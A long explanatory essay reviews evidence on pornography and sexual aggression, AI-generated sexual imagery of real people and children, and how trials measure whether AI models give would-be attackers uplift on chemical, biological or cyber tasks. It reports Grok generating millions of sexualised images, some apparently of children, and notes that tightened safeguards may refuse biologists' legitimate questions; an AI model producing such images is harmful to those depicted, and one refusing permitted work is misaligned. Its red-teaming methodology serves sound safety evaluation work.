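*A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries. It included general-population surveys of aggressive acts and excluded surveys of attitudes alone. The pooled correlation was 0.28, according to *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression via Sexual Scripts*, so pornography use and sexual aggression shared about 8% of their variation. The association was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression.

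Later papers describe the same result in different ways. *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* reports that the association was weaker in longitudinal studies, while the paper on perceived realism reports no significant difference between study designs. Both can be right, because the averages being compared are imprecise and the difference between them may be due to chance.

Christopher Ferguson, who had earlier tested the noise-blast task, and the criminologist Richard Hartley reached a different conclusion in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020). They examined more than 50 studies, including surveys, laboratory experiments and comparisons of whole populations. They found no association between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression, and the evidence for one was particularly weak in longitudinal studies. Violent pornography was weakly correlated with aggression, but they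 could not tell whether selection or reinforcement explained the correlation. Hartley's university, UTSA (2020), went further in its press release, announcing that the findings suggest "no connection" between pornography and sexual violence.

The two teams disagree partly because they averaged different things. Wright and colleagues' main estimate covers pornography use in general, while Ferguson and Hartley separated violent from non-violent material. *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men*, a survey of almost 2,000 heterosexual men, supports that distinction. Men who had more often chosen to watch violent pornography were slightly more likely to report sexual violence in the past year, but pornography use as a whole had no significant association with it.

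Confounding could account for much of the rest. *The Role of Pornography Use in Intimate Partner Violence in Different-Sex Couples* cites research in which men's sex drive explained effects that earlier studies had attributed to pornography. To adjust a correlation between pornography use (x) and aggression (y) for a third factor (z), researchers can calculate

*adjusted r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))*

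If sex drive correlates at 0.5 with pornography use and at 0.4 with aggression, adjusting for it shrinks a raw correlation of 0.28 between pornography use and aggression to 0.10. A review that combines raw correlations and one that combines adjusted ones could therefore disagree about the same studies. But adjusting for hostility towards women would risk overcontrol, as in the dispute over British teenagers' games, because pornography may increase that hostility.

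The findings also depend on which outcomes a study measures. *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes* (Burnay, Kepes and Bushman, 2022) found positive associations between sexualised media and aggressive behaviour, thoughts and attitudes. But the review covered sexualised media in general, and thoughts and attitudes are only proxies for assault. Even studies that ask about acts often fail to separate consensual rough sex from coercion. If people who watch pornography are more willing to try consensual spanking, such a study could record the spanking as aggression.

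Ferguson and Hartley also found smaller effects in studies with better methods, and larger ones in studies that cited only research favouring their hypothesis. This is reason to doubt the larger estimates, although reviewers also have some discretion in how they judge quality and correct for publication bias.

The two reviews disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both are consistent with the idea that men who watch violent pornography are more sexually aggressive than other men, but neither shows that the pornography is the cause.

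### Czech crime after legalisation

Population studies compare places or periods with different access to pornography, which avoids the problem that individuals choose whether to watch it. Communist Czechoslovakia banned all pornography. Enforcement loosened after the revolution of November 1989, and within a few years publishers were selling millions of pornographic magazines. The sexologist Milton Diamond and two Czech colleagues compared police figures from the 15 to 17 years before the change with those from the 18 years after it.

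Reports of rape rose briefly and then returned to their earlier level of roughly 500 to 750 a year. Reports of child sexual abuse and of lesser offences such as indecent exposure fell. Robbery, assault and non-sexual murder rose. Diamond's team concluded that pornography had replaced some sexual offences.

For child sexual abuse, the comparison is weak because reports had been falling since the early 1970s. If reports fall steadily by 20 a year, the average for 1990 to 2007 will be 340 lower than the average for 1974 to 1989, even if legalisation has no effect. The team tested the difference between these averages without using an interrupted time series, which would have modelled the earlier trend.

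Police figures also depend on more than the number of offences:

*recorded offences = actual offences × share reported to police × share of reports that police record*

If actual rapes fall by 10% while the share reported rises from 10% to 12%, recorded rapes rise by 8%. After 1989, Czech victims' organisations appeared, police received training in how to treat victims, and from 2000 the law counted more acts as rape. These changes should have raised the number of recorded rapes, so the fact that it stayed stable is some evidence that actual rapes did not increase. But people who had learned to distrust the communist police may have been slow to report any crime.

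The figures for child abuse are harder to interpret. They peaked in 1995 and 1998, which the researchers attribute largely to a government campaign against child prostitution. The researchers also cite evidence of false accusations in custody disputes. If policing could produce the peaks, changes in policing could also have contributed to the falls.

The end of communism also changed the economy, policing, travel and sexual relationships at the same time. In January 1990 an amnesty released most of the country's prisoners, which may have contributed to the rise in other crimes. No Czech region kept the old ban, so none could serve as a comparison.

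Researchers have reported similar patterns in Denmark, Japan, Croatia and several other places, which makes coincidence in any one country a less likely explanation. The patterns could still have a common cause other than pornography, since countries that legalise it tend to become more liberal in other ways too. *The Prevalence of Domestic Violence in the Lives of Female Heterosexual Partners* relays the objection that victims report too few rapes for such comparisons to be reliable. It adds that pornography viewing and sexual violence against women both rose in the United States during the Covid lockdowns. That comparison is no more reliable, because lockdowns also confined women with abusive partners.

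### Broadband in Norway and Germany

A Norwegian study, *Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013), has a stronger design. A public programme with limited funding extended broadband across the country between 2000 and 2008, so some areas got access before others for reasons that may have had little to do with crime. The study used this rollout as an instrument for internet use and found that internet use substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes.

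They considered three explanations for the increase: the internet might lead victims to report more offences, bring offenders into contact with victims, or make some people more likely to offend, possibly through pornography. Using data on individual reporting, police investigations and convictions, they found no sign that reporting explained the increase. They concluded that the internet probably did make some people more likely to offend.

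The rise in convictions makes it less plausible that only reporting increased, but changes in policing could also have contributed. Online messages and photographs can give police evidence they would once have lacked, so convictions could rise without more offences. The team also measured internet use rather than pornography use, and inferred the role of pornography by excluding other explanations. Norway banned the sale of hard-core pornography until 2006, so broadband may have changed access more there than in countries where shops already sold it.

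The size of the estimate raises another doubt. In an early draft, each additional percentage point of internet use was associated with 0.14 more reported rapes per 100,000 people. Internet use in Norway grew by roughly 50 percentage points, which implies 7 more reported rapes per 100,000, according to a post on the political science site Good Authority. The total rate was about 15 per 100,000, so the internet would have caused almost half of all reported rapes. That calculation assumes that the effect is the same for everyone who goes online, whereas an instrumental-variable estimate measures the effect only on people whose internet use depended on the rollout.

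*The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte 2017) found a different result in Germany. It used the fact that households more than 4,200 metres from a telephone distribution point could not get ordinary broadband. Engineers had chosen the locations of these points in the 1960s, when distance did not affect telephone service. Broadband reduced reported child sexual abuse in the three western states with data on it, and had no effect on rape in the two states with data on rape. Nolte found no effect on the share of cases that police solved, and only weak evidence that broadband increased reporting. If broadband did increase reporting, abuse fell by more than the records show. The published version, *The internet effects on sex crime offenses* (Diegmann 2019, the same economist under a new surname), also concluded that internet use replaced some sex crime.

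But the size of the German estimate is even harder to believe. By that estimate, each additional percentage point of broadband coverage reduced child abuse cases by 0.059 per 10,000 people. Coverage rose from nothing to 84%, which implies a fall of about 5 cases per 10,000, but police had recorded only about 1 per 10,000 before broadband arrived. The municipalities that determine the estimate may differ from the average one, but the study is still better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

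American studies also disagree. *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet* (Kendall, 2006) compared states between 1998 and 2003 and found that rape fell as internet use grew, especially among offenders aged 15 to 19, while other crimes showed no apparent change. *When You Can't Tube… Impact of a Major YouTube Outage on Rapes* (Gibbons and Rossi, 2021) found more rapes in the 24 hours after YouTube failed in October 2018, and argued that people had turned to pornography instead. The blog post *Does YouTube outages cause rape?* calls that mechanism improbable. A single outage is also weak evidence, because something else unusual about that day could have caused the rise.

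Recent US age-check laws probably reduced pornography viewing too little for crime figures to reveal any effect on rape. They otherwise seem a cleaner test, since 25 states introduced them at different times and Pornhub blocked access in most of those states. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked the browsing of a panel of adults. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on leading adult sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. Another 30 continued through location-hiding software, 10 moved to sites that had not complied, and 10 disappeared. If pornography caused one rape in ten and the effect were proportional to viewing time, the laws would prevent about one rape in a hundred.

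This evidence does not support a confident claim that pornography raises or lowers sexual violence overall. The best-designed studies examined broadband rather than pornography itself, and their results conflict.

### AI images that harm people whatever viewers do next

Much of the harm from AI-generated sexual material doesn't depend on whether pornography replaces sexual violence or encourages it. When someone makes a sexual image of a real person without consent, the person depicted can suffer humiliation, blackmail or harassment even if no viewer commits an assault. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, considers sexual deepfakes of children a form of abuse. It reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

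The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X then restricted the feature that produced them. Researchers can show that such a feature causes harm by establishing who appeared in the images and what happened to those people, without having to show that the images changed the viewers.

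Some images that appear to show nobody real still involve real children. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University found more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. Offenders also train existing models further on images of known victims. Material would be "wholly synthetic" only if the model that produced it had been trained on neither kind of image, and a viewer or police officer usually cannot tell this from the picture.

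Realistic synthetic images also burden investigators, who must work out whether a child needs rescue. Suppose 50 of 1,000 seized images show an unidentified victim. Adding 4,000 convincing synthetic images would lower the share from 5% to 1%, so a team with time to examine 100 images at random would find, on average, one image of a victim instead of five.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. This is strong evidence that the supply is growing, though better detection may explain some of the growth. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million reports related to AI in 2025, but this is not a count of AI-generated images. Bloomberg reported that the great majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected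 abuse material in data collected to train its models.

### Whether wholly synthetic material changes offending

No published study appears to have measured whether access to wholly synthetic sexual images of children raises or lowers abuse. The closest evidence concerns people who viewed images of real children. A 2011 meta-analysis by Michael Seto, Karl Hanson and Kelly Babchishin found that about one in eight online offenders had an official record of an earlier sexual offence involving contact with a victim. In studies that used self-reports, about half admitted one. Over follow-ups of up to six years, about 2% were caught committing a new contact offence.

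The first two figures show that many people who view such images have also abused someone. This could be because people already inclined to abuse seek out the images, or because the images reinforce that inclination. The low rate of new offences is evidence against the idea that most viewers soon go on to commit contact abuse. But many offences go undetected, and people with a conviction are often under supervision. None of the three figures shows what the same people would have done without the images.

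The Finnish group Protect Children anonymously surveyed people searching for abuse material on the dark web, and more than a third of respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing it. This is a serious warning sign, but the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot establish whether viewing the material led them to seek contact.

Child-protection organisations generally reject the idea that synthetic material could be a safe outlet. They argue that it can feed sexual interest in children, make abuse seem normal and help offenders to groom victims. Diamond and the Czech researchers condemned the use of real children but suggested that artificial material might serve as a substitute. *Producing artificial Child Pornography in order to reduce Child Molestation?*, by Schirrmacher, criticises this idea. The Czech figures are poor evidence for substitution, because they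 do not record whether any potential offender used such material, and reports of abuse had been falling for years before the law changed.

Governments have legislated without knowing whether synthetic images of child abuse replace abuse or encourage it. Britain prohibits realistic synthetic images and many drawings. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography in 2002, partly because it considered the link to actual abuse "contingent and indirect". Congress passed a narrower law the next year that covers obscene images even when no real child exists. A government can reasonably justify a ban by the harm to depicted children and the burden on investigators, but nobody has tested the causal claim that a ban will also reduce contact offences.

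Sexual role-play with a chatbot raises the same three hypotheses, but unlike a video, a chatbot can adapt to the user and approve of what they propose. That could make role-play a more satisfying substitute for harmful behaviour, or a more effective way to rehearse coercion if the chatbot's characters always give in. The distress of Replika users who lost erotic role-play shows that some people become attached to it, but doesn't show how they treat others.

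### Studies that researchers could run lawfully

Researchers cannot give anyone illegal material, and no likely finding would justify creating it, but they can study people who have already sought help. Confidential prevention programmes could ask clients at regular intervals about their use of synthetic material, their urges and their behaviour, then compare periods of heavier and lighter use in the same person. The programmes would need to tell clients in advance which disclosures staff must report to the authorities. Stress could still increase both use and urges, so the result would be suggestive rather than conclusive.

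Trials can also randomly assign a protective measure instead of exposure. An Australian team led by Jeremy Prichard advertised a fake site for legal pornography featuring young-looking adults, and randomly showed some visitors a warning. Certain warnings reduced the number of people who tried to enter. The site contained no pornography, so the trial exposed nobody to harmful material. A similar trial could test whether a warning or an offer of counselling stops people from asking an AI system for abusive images, but it would measure further attempts, not assaults.

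For role-play between adults, a company could go further and randomly assign consenting adult users to its ordinary chatbot or to a version whose characters end a scene when the user ignores a refusal. Neither version would depict minors or real people. After a year, confidential questionnaires would ask users whether they had pressured or forced anyone into sex. Partners who agreed to take part would answer separately, because users might answer less honestly after a chatbot had repeatedly enforced a refusal. If 4% of users of the ordinary chatbot reported such behaviour and the safeguard reduced this to 3%, the trial would need about 5,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

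New laws and sudden restrictions on image generators could provide natural experiments at the population level. Researchers should first check how far use fell, since people may evade a restriction as easily as they evaded the age checks. They should measure offences with both police records and anonymous surveys of victims, because a campaign against synthetic images may change what people report and what police look for.

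## Designing a trial of whether AI helps people do harm

A misuse trial tests whether AI makes people better at causing harm, assuming they already intend to. Research on pornography differs in that it tests whether content changes what people want to do. In a misuse trial, researchers set a harmless version of a harmful task, give AI to a random half of the participants, and measure the misuse uplift, which is the difference between the two groups in how many people finish.

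Few teams have much practice designing these trials. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who discussed 16 studies, seven of them on misuse. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues drew nine recurring challenges and nine solutions from the interviews. The table pairs each challenge with a solution that could help.

| Challenge | Proposed solution |
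|---|---|
| A task covers only some routes to the harm | A shared library of test tasks |
| The right tools for the control group are unclear | Agreed sets of tools for common settings |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | Phased product launches, studied as natural experiments |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Training, or randomising within skill levels |
| The model changes during the study | Access to a fixed version |
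| Controls use AI, or the groups share what they learn | Monitoring, blocked websites and separate rooms |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Adjustments in the analysis |
| Secrecy hides how a study worked | Fuller details for vetted readers |
| Results date quickly | Agreed reference points for comparing studies |

One interviewee also suggested piloting a study with AI agents before recruiting people, which could expose badly designed tasks cheaply. Of the nine problems, Paskov and colleagues considered only the changing model specific to language models. Researchers in other fields have met versions of the other eight, though their usual remedies don't always work in language model studies.

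### The threat and the actor

Researchers need to design a trial around a particular kind of attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes writing down six of the attacker's attributes before the study begins: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. For example, the attacker could be a criminal who wants to steal customer records from small firms. He has taken a year of programming courses, knows nothing about computer security, works alone on a home laptop, has $2,000, and will give up after six weeks. Researchers can use these details to decide whom to recruit, whether to test individuals or teams, what to provide, and when to stop.

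AI developers are rarely this specific. Zhang compared twelve developers' safety policies. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all.

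When researchers don't specify in advance which attacker a trial is about, the problem usually shows only once the results are out. Suppose such a trial finds no uplift among biology undergraduates. The company calls its model safe, and a critic replies that the real danger is a team with doctorates, yet neither is misreading the data.

### People who stand in for attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they look for people with similar skills. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the company Nemesys Insights of how well non-experts could plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For most of these domains, the researchers set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge. Participants in the chemical part, for example, needed at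 least one college-level course in the subject but could not have a degree in it. These limits exclude people who would fail with any help and people who would succeed without it. The team invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 ended up in the study.

It is easier to match participants to real attackers on skills than on motives. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a profile of about a page describing an invented attacker's life, radicalisation and aims. This may help a student think like the attacker, but doesn't give them a wish to hurt anyone. Weak motivation shows in the logs as long idle periods, early exits and abandoned attempts.

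Using volunteers in place of real attackers could bias the result in either direction. A determined attacker might keep searching the web until he found what a bored volunteer missed, which would mean the trial overstates what AI adds. But he might also question a model for weeks where the volunteer accepts its first answer, and then the trial would understate it.

Paying people for success makes them try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to use AI secretly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) paid most participants in the written tasks an hourly rate, with no bonus for performance. They argue that these participants had little reason to cheat. Hourly pay also gave participants less reason to persist with a hard problem.

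### A harmless task that people can finish

The task should require the same skills as the harmful one without creating the danger. For the invented thief, researchers could build a practice network, hide a file on it, and count the participants who retrieve it within six weeks.

Biology is harder to imitate. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted routine laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus, but used harmless materials. Participants were given the laboratory and the materials, so the trial could not show whether AI helps people obtain them. Every misuse trial leaves out something like this. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift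 on one route to a harm does not rule out uplift on the others.

Gupta and colleagues covered more of the steps toward harm by asking participants to write plans, which experts then rated. Because nobody can carry out the plans, the ratings are experts' guesses about whether the plans would work.

A task can also be so hard that almost nobody finishes it, with or without AI. Active Site's pilot work had suggested that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence of tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with completion so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The opposite mistake is to choose a task that nearly all the controls finish, which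 leaves little room for AI to improve the completion rate.

A pilot should reveal either problem, but Active Site's did not. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials. Researchers can also record milestones, as Hong's team did. Milestones provide information about people who got only partway, but they are proxies, since someone who completes four steps out of five has produced nothing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming one primary outcome in advance.

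### What the control group may use

The control group's tools determine which marginal risk the trial measures. To measure how much AI adds to the risk from internet access alone, the control group needs the internet without AI. This is increasingly difficult to provide because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results.

Active Site blocked AI services on both the laptops and the network. The control group could read online forums but not post questions, and they had no email or messaging. The two groups worked in separate spaces. In an exit survey, four of the 76 controls reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Researchers have far less control in an online study. Zhang and colleagues could log what participants did on the study's own platform, but not what they did on other devices.

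One interviewee expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. Suppose AI raises the task completion rate from 5% to 10%, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's completion rate rises to 6%, the measured difference shrinks from five percentage points to four, and the trial needs about 720 people per group instead of 430. Warning signs of cheating include suspiciously fast or polished answers and mistakes typical of a chatbot. Some interviewees recommended letting participants admit to cheating after the study without losing their pay.

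Excluding people in the control group who cheat may remove its most determined members, who most resemble attackers. The guidelines therefore make the intention-to-treat comparison the main analysis and use compliance records as a secondary check. They also recommend giving controls the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that the benefits of a better-designed interface aren't mistaken for effects of the model.

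### Which model, and with which safeguards

The best protection against unannounced updates is an agreement with the developer to keep one version of the model available throughout the trial. Without such an agreement, researchers can ask the model the same harmless questions every morning and look for a sudden change in the answers or a jump in refusals.

Active Site let the treatment change during its trial. The AI group gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. This was reasonable because a real attacker would have switched too, but it meant that the trial measured the effect of access to the leading models of that summer rather than any particular model. Zhang and colleagues also added a new model partway through, though only 11% of participants used it.

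If a model refuses to answer, participants gain little, and the trial may report no uplift from a model that could have helped them. Researchers can detect this by counting refusals in the logs and checking whether people gave up after them. Whether it is a flaw depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A trial with the usual safeguards estimates the effect of the product as sold, while one without them estimates what could happen if the safeguards failed or the developer released the weights. Active Site's trial used versions without the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

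With enough participants, a trial can answer both questions by randomising people to no AI, the model with safeguards, or the model without them. The difference between the last two groups estimates how much the safeguards achieve, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to pay for better ones. Such a trial needs the developer's cooperation, secure premises, and a task that is harmless even if everyone succeeds.

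### Training and time

A trial underestimates how dangerous a model is when participants use it badly. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of general training in using language models before randomising them, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups. Even so, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, although doing so might have helped them work out why an experiment had failed.

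Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the AI does the task alone. If the AI does better alone than people do with its help, the participants are not getting the most out of it. Zhang and colleagues often found this pattern in their biology tests, which were all computer-based. The comparison is less useful for physical tasks.

The amount of training participants should get in using AI depends on whether the trial measures how well people use a model now or how well they will use it in a few years. One interviewee complained that studies often confuse the two. A developer that cannot withdraw a model needs to know how well people will use it later. It could recruit experienced AI users as well as typical ones, and treat the experienced group's results as a rough forecast.

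Participants should have about as much time as a real attacker would. Zhang and colleagues gave people up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while Active Site's participants had 39 four-hour sessions. If many people are still making progress when time runs out, the limit was probably too short. But in a longer trial, participants are more likely to drop out or talk to each other, and the developer is more likely to update the model.

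Researchers can also mistake the effect of extra time for uplift. In Gupta and colleagues' study, one group wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. The team compared the two versions to estimate how much the model improves an existing plan. But people often improve a plan when they return to it the next day, and no group revised its plans without AI. Adding a fourth group that did so would have let the team separate the effect of the model from the effect of a second attempt.

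### Scoring without knowing who had AI

A grader who expects AI to be dangerous may give higher marks to the people who used it. In Active Site's trial, participants submitted their work under code numbers. Two couriers who took no part in the analysis collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the staff who measured them didn't know which group each sample came from.

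Grading written plans takes more care because it requires judgement. In Gupta and colleagues' study, at least two technical experts and two specialists in areas such as terrorism graded each plan without being told whether its author had used AI. If two scores on an 11-point scale differed by three points or more, another expert joined the grading. The guidelines suggest setting a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

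Language models have recognisable habits of style, so graders can sometimes tell which plans were written with AI even without labels. Researchers can test for this by asking graders to guess which group each plan came from. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed, and the scores may partly reflect what graders think of AI. A task with a measurable result, such as retrieving a hidden file, avoids the problem.

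Participants always know whether they have AI. Those in the control group may get discouraged, and those with a chatbot may work harder or relax too soon. These reactions make it harder to attribute the result to the model's abilities alone. Whether to treat them as a bias is debatable, because real attackers also have expectations about AI.

### How many people, and how strong the evidence

The formula used earlier for suicide trials also works here. Suppose 5% of people finish the task without AI and 10% with it. Then

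*people per group = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430*

If AI raises completion from 20% to 40% instead, the answer is about 80. Both changes double the completion rate, but the second difference is four times as large. This is another reason to avoid very hard tasks.

A study of the median size, 110 people split into two equal groups, has only about a 17% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%. The chance would reach 80% if AI raised completion from 5% to about 23%.

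These figures use the usual threshold of p below 0.05. The guidelines recommend p below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early results in a young field set precedents and that researchers have many ways to analyse the same data. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

Vaccaro and colleagues take the opposite view for misuse. Overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so they would keep the significance threshold at 0.05 and raise the power to at least 95%. They also warn that strict corrections for testing many outcomes can hide real dangers, so they want researchers to report the uncorrected p-values as well.

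| Rise in completion | p < 0.05, 80% power | p < 0.005, 80% power | p < 0.05, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 per group | 730 per group | 710 per group |
| 20% to 40% | 80 per group | 130 per group | 130 per group |

With roughly 720 people per group, a team can either cut the chance of a false positive from 5% to 0.5%, or cut the chance of missing a real doubling to 5%, down from 20%. The worst choice is to adopt the stricter 0.5% threshold without recruiting more people, because a trial with 430 per group would then miss the rise from 5% to 10% about half the time.

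For decisions about dangerous models, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument. The guidelines cover every kind of AI trial, including studies of office productivity, where the usual danger is an exaggerated benefit. But false alarms also do harm, since a company that tightens its safeguards may refuse legitimate questions from biologists. A company could treat p below 0.05 as grounds for temporary safeguards and a second trial, and require p below 0.005 before claiming that a model has been shown to provide uplift.

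The size of the effect that a trial is designed to detect matters more than the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. That is too large for many threats. A trial with 95% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25% needs only about 76 people per group, but it would have roughly a 22% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%.

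The ratio also becomes infinite when no one in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has made something newly possible and that the model deserves the closest scrutiny. But one success among 50 people with AI and none among 50 without could easily be luck. Reports should therefore also give the difference in percentage points and its confidence interval.

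### Showing that uplift is small

"No significant difference" often means only that a trial was too small. Suppose five of the 100 people in each group finish the task. The estimated uplift is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. The result is compatible with AI having no effect and with AI more than doubling the completion rate, from 5% to 11%, so a company could not fairly report it as evidence of safety.

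An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin, the smallest uplift that would worry them, and then ask whether the data exclude anything that large. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Test whether the data reject an uplift of +5 points or more.
2. Test whether they reject a loss of 5 points or more.
3. If they reject both, conclude that any effect lies between −5 and +5 points.

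At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside the margin. If 5% of people finish the task and AI makes no difference, about 330 people per group give an 80% chance of passing both tests. For a safety decision only the first test matters, because a model that makes attackers less successful doesn't add to the danger. That test alone needs about 235 people per group.

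The researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the data, because almost any trial can pass if the margin is wide enough. They also have to justify it by the harm at stake, since five percentage points might be tolerable for petty fraud but not for a weapon that could kill thousands. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, and a margin of one point needs nearly 5,900 people per group. A laboratory trial of that size is unlikely, so trials can rule out large uplift but not small increases in the risk of a catastrophe.

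### The result that would change a decision

Before the trial starts, the people who will act on it should write down what they would do after each possible result. Under Gupta and colleagues' rule, uplift was material only if the improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and equal to at least 10% of that measure's scale. Both conditions had to hold for people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and for people who revised an earlier one. If the trial found material uplift, the next steps were to add safeguards and repeat the test.

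A rule like this prevents a company from explaining away an unwelcome result, but each added condition makes it easier to miss a danger. If experts judged that AI raised a plan's chance of success from 2% to 8%, the chance would have quadrupled without meeting the 10% condition. Repeated retesting can also let a dangerous model pass by chance. Suppose a trial detects a dangerous model 80% of the time. If new safeguards achieve nothing and the company retests up to three times, the model has a 49% chance of passing at least once. The plan should therefore limit the number of retests or combine their results.

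Active Site also collected predictions before anyone knew the outcome. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers called them a very useful reference point. Comparing the result with them shows whether it should change anyone's mind, and makes it harder to say afterwards that everyone had expected it.

A trial may finish too late to inform a decision about releasing a model. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. A trial with 430 people per group would cost nearly $11 million if the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, but it would probably cost less because most of the expense is fixed. Adding another model to a trial is fairly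 cheap for the same reason.

The METR post therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker tests for each release in between. It also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because development can take months. This schedule works if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would have to finish the trial before publishing them.

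## What misuse uplift trials have found

In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI did not significantly help novices complete a demanding sequence of biology tasks. In another study, AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems they solved at a computer. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and the models were largely the same. In most of the few trials of newer models, trained scientists wrote plans.

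### The first studies

Two studies from 2024 are now only of historical interest. RAND, a US research organisation, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64), and the models dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 among 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

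Misuse uplift trials remained rare. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers, credits only Anthropic with running one. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site began its eight-week trial in June 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half had a background in a biological science. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Staff told participants what each task should produce, but not how to do it or which of the available materials to use.

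Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence. Hong and colleagues report that four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the controls (p = 0.059). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which tests only whether AI helps. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.1. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was statistically significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%), but that is not an intention-to-treat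 comparison. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the model's assumptions hold, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered one, though other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

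The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These leads are not independent evidence, because participants had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist. They do suggest that AI helped people get started.

Participants' experience of the models helps explain why the effect was modest. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models often gave wrong answers on a task involving DNA sequences. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

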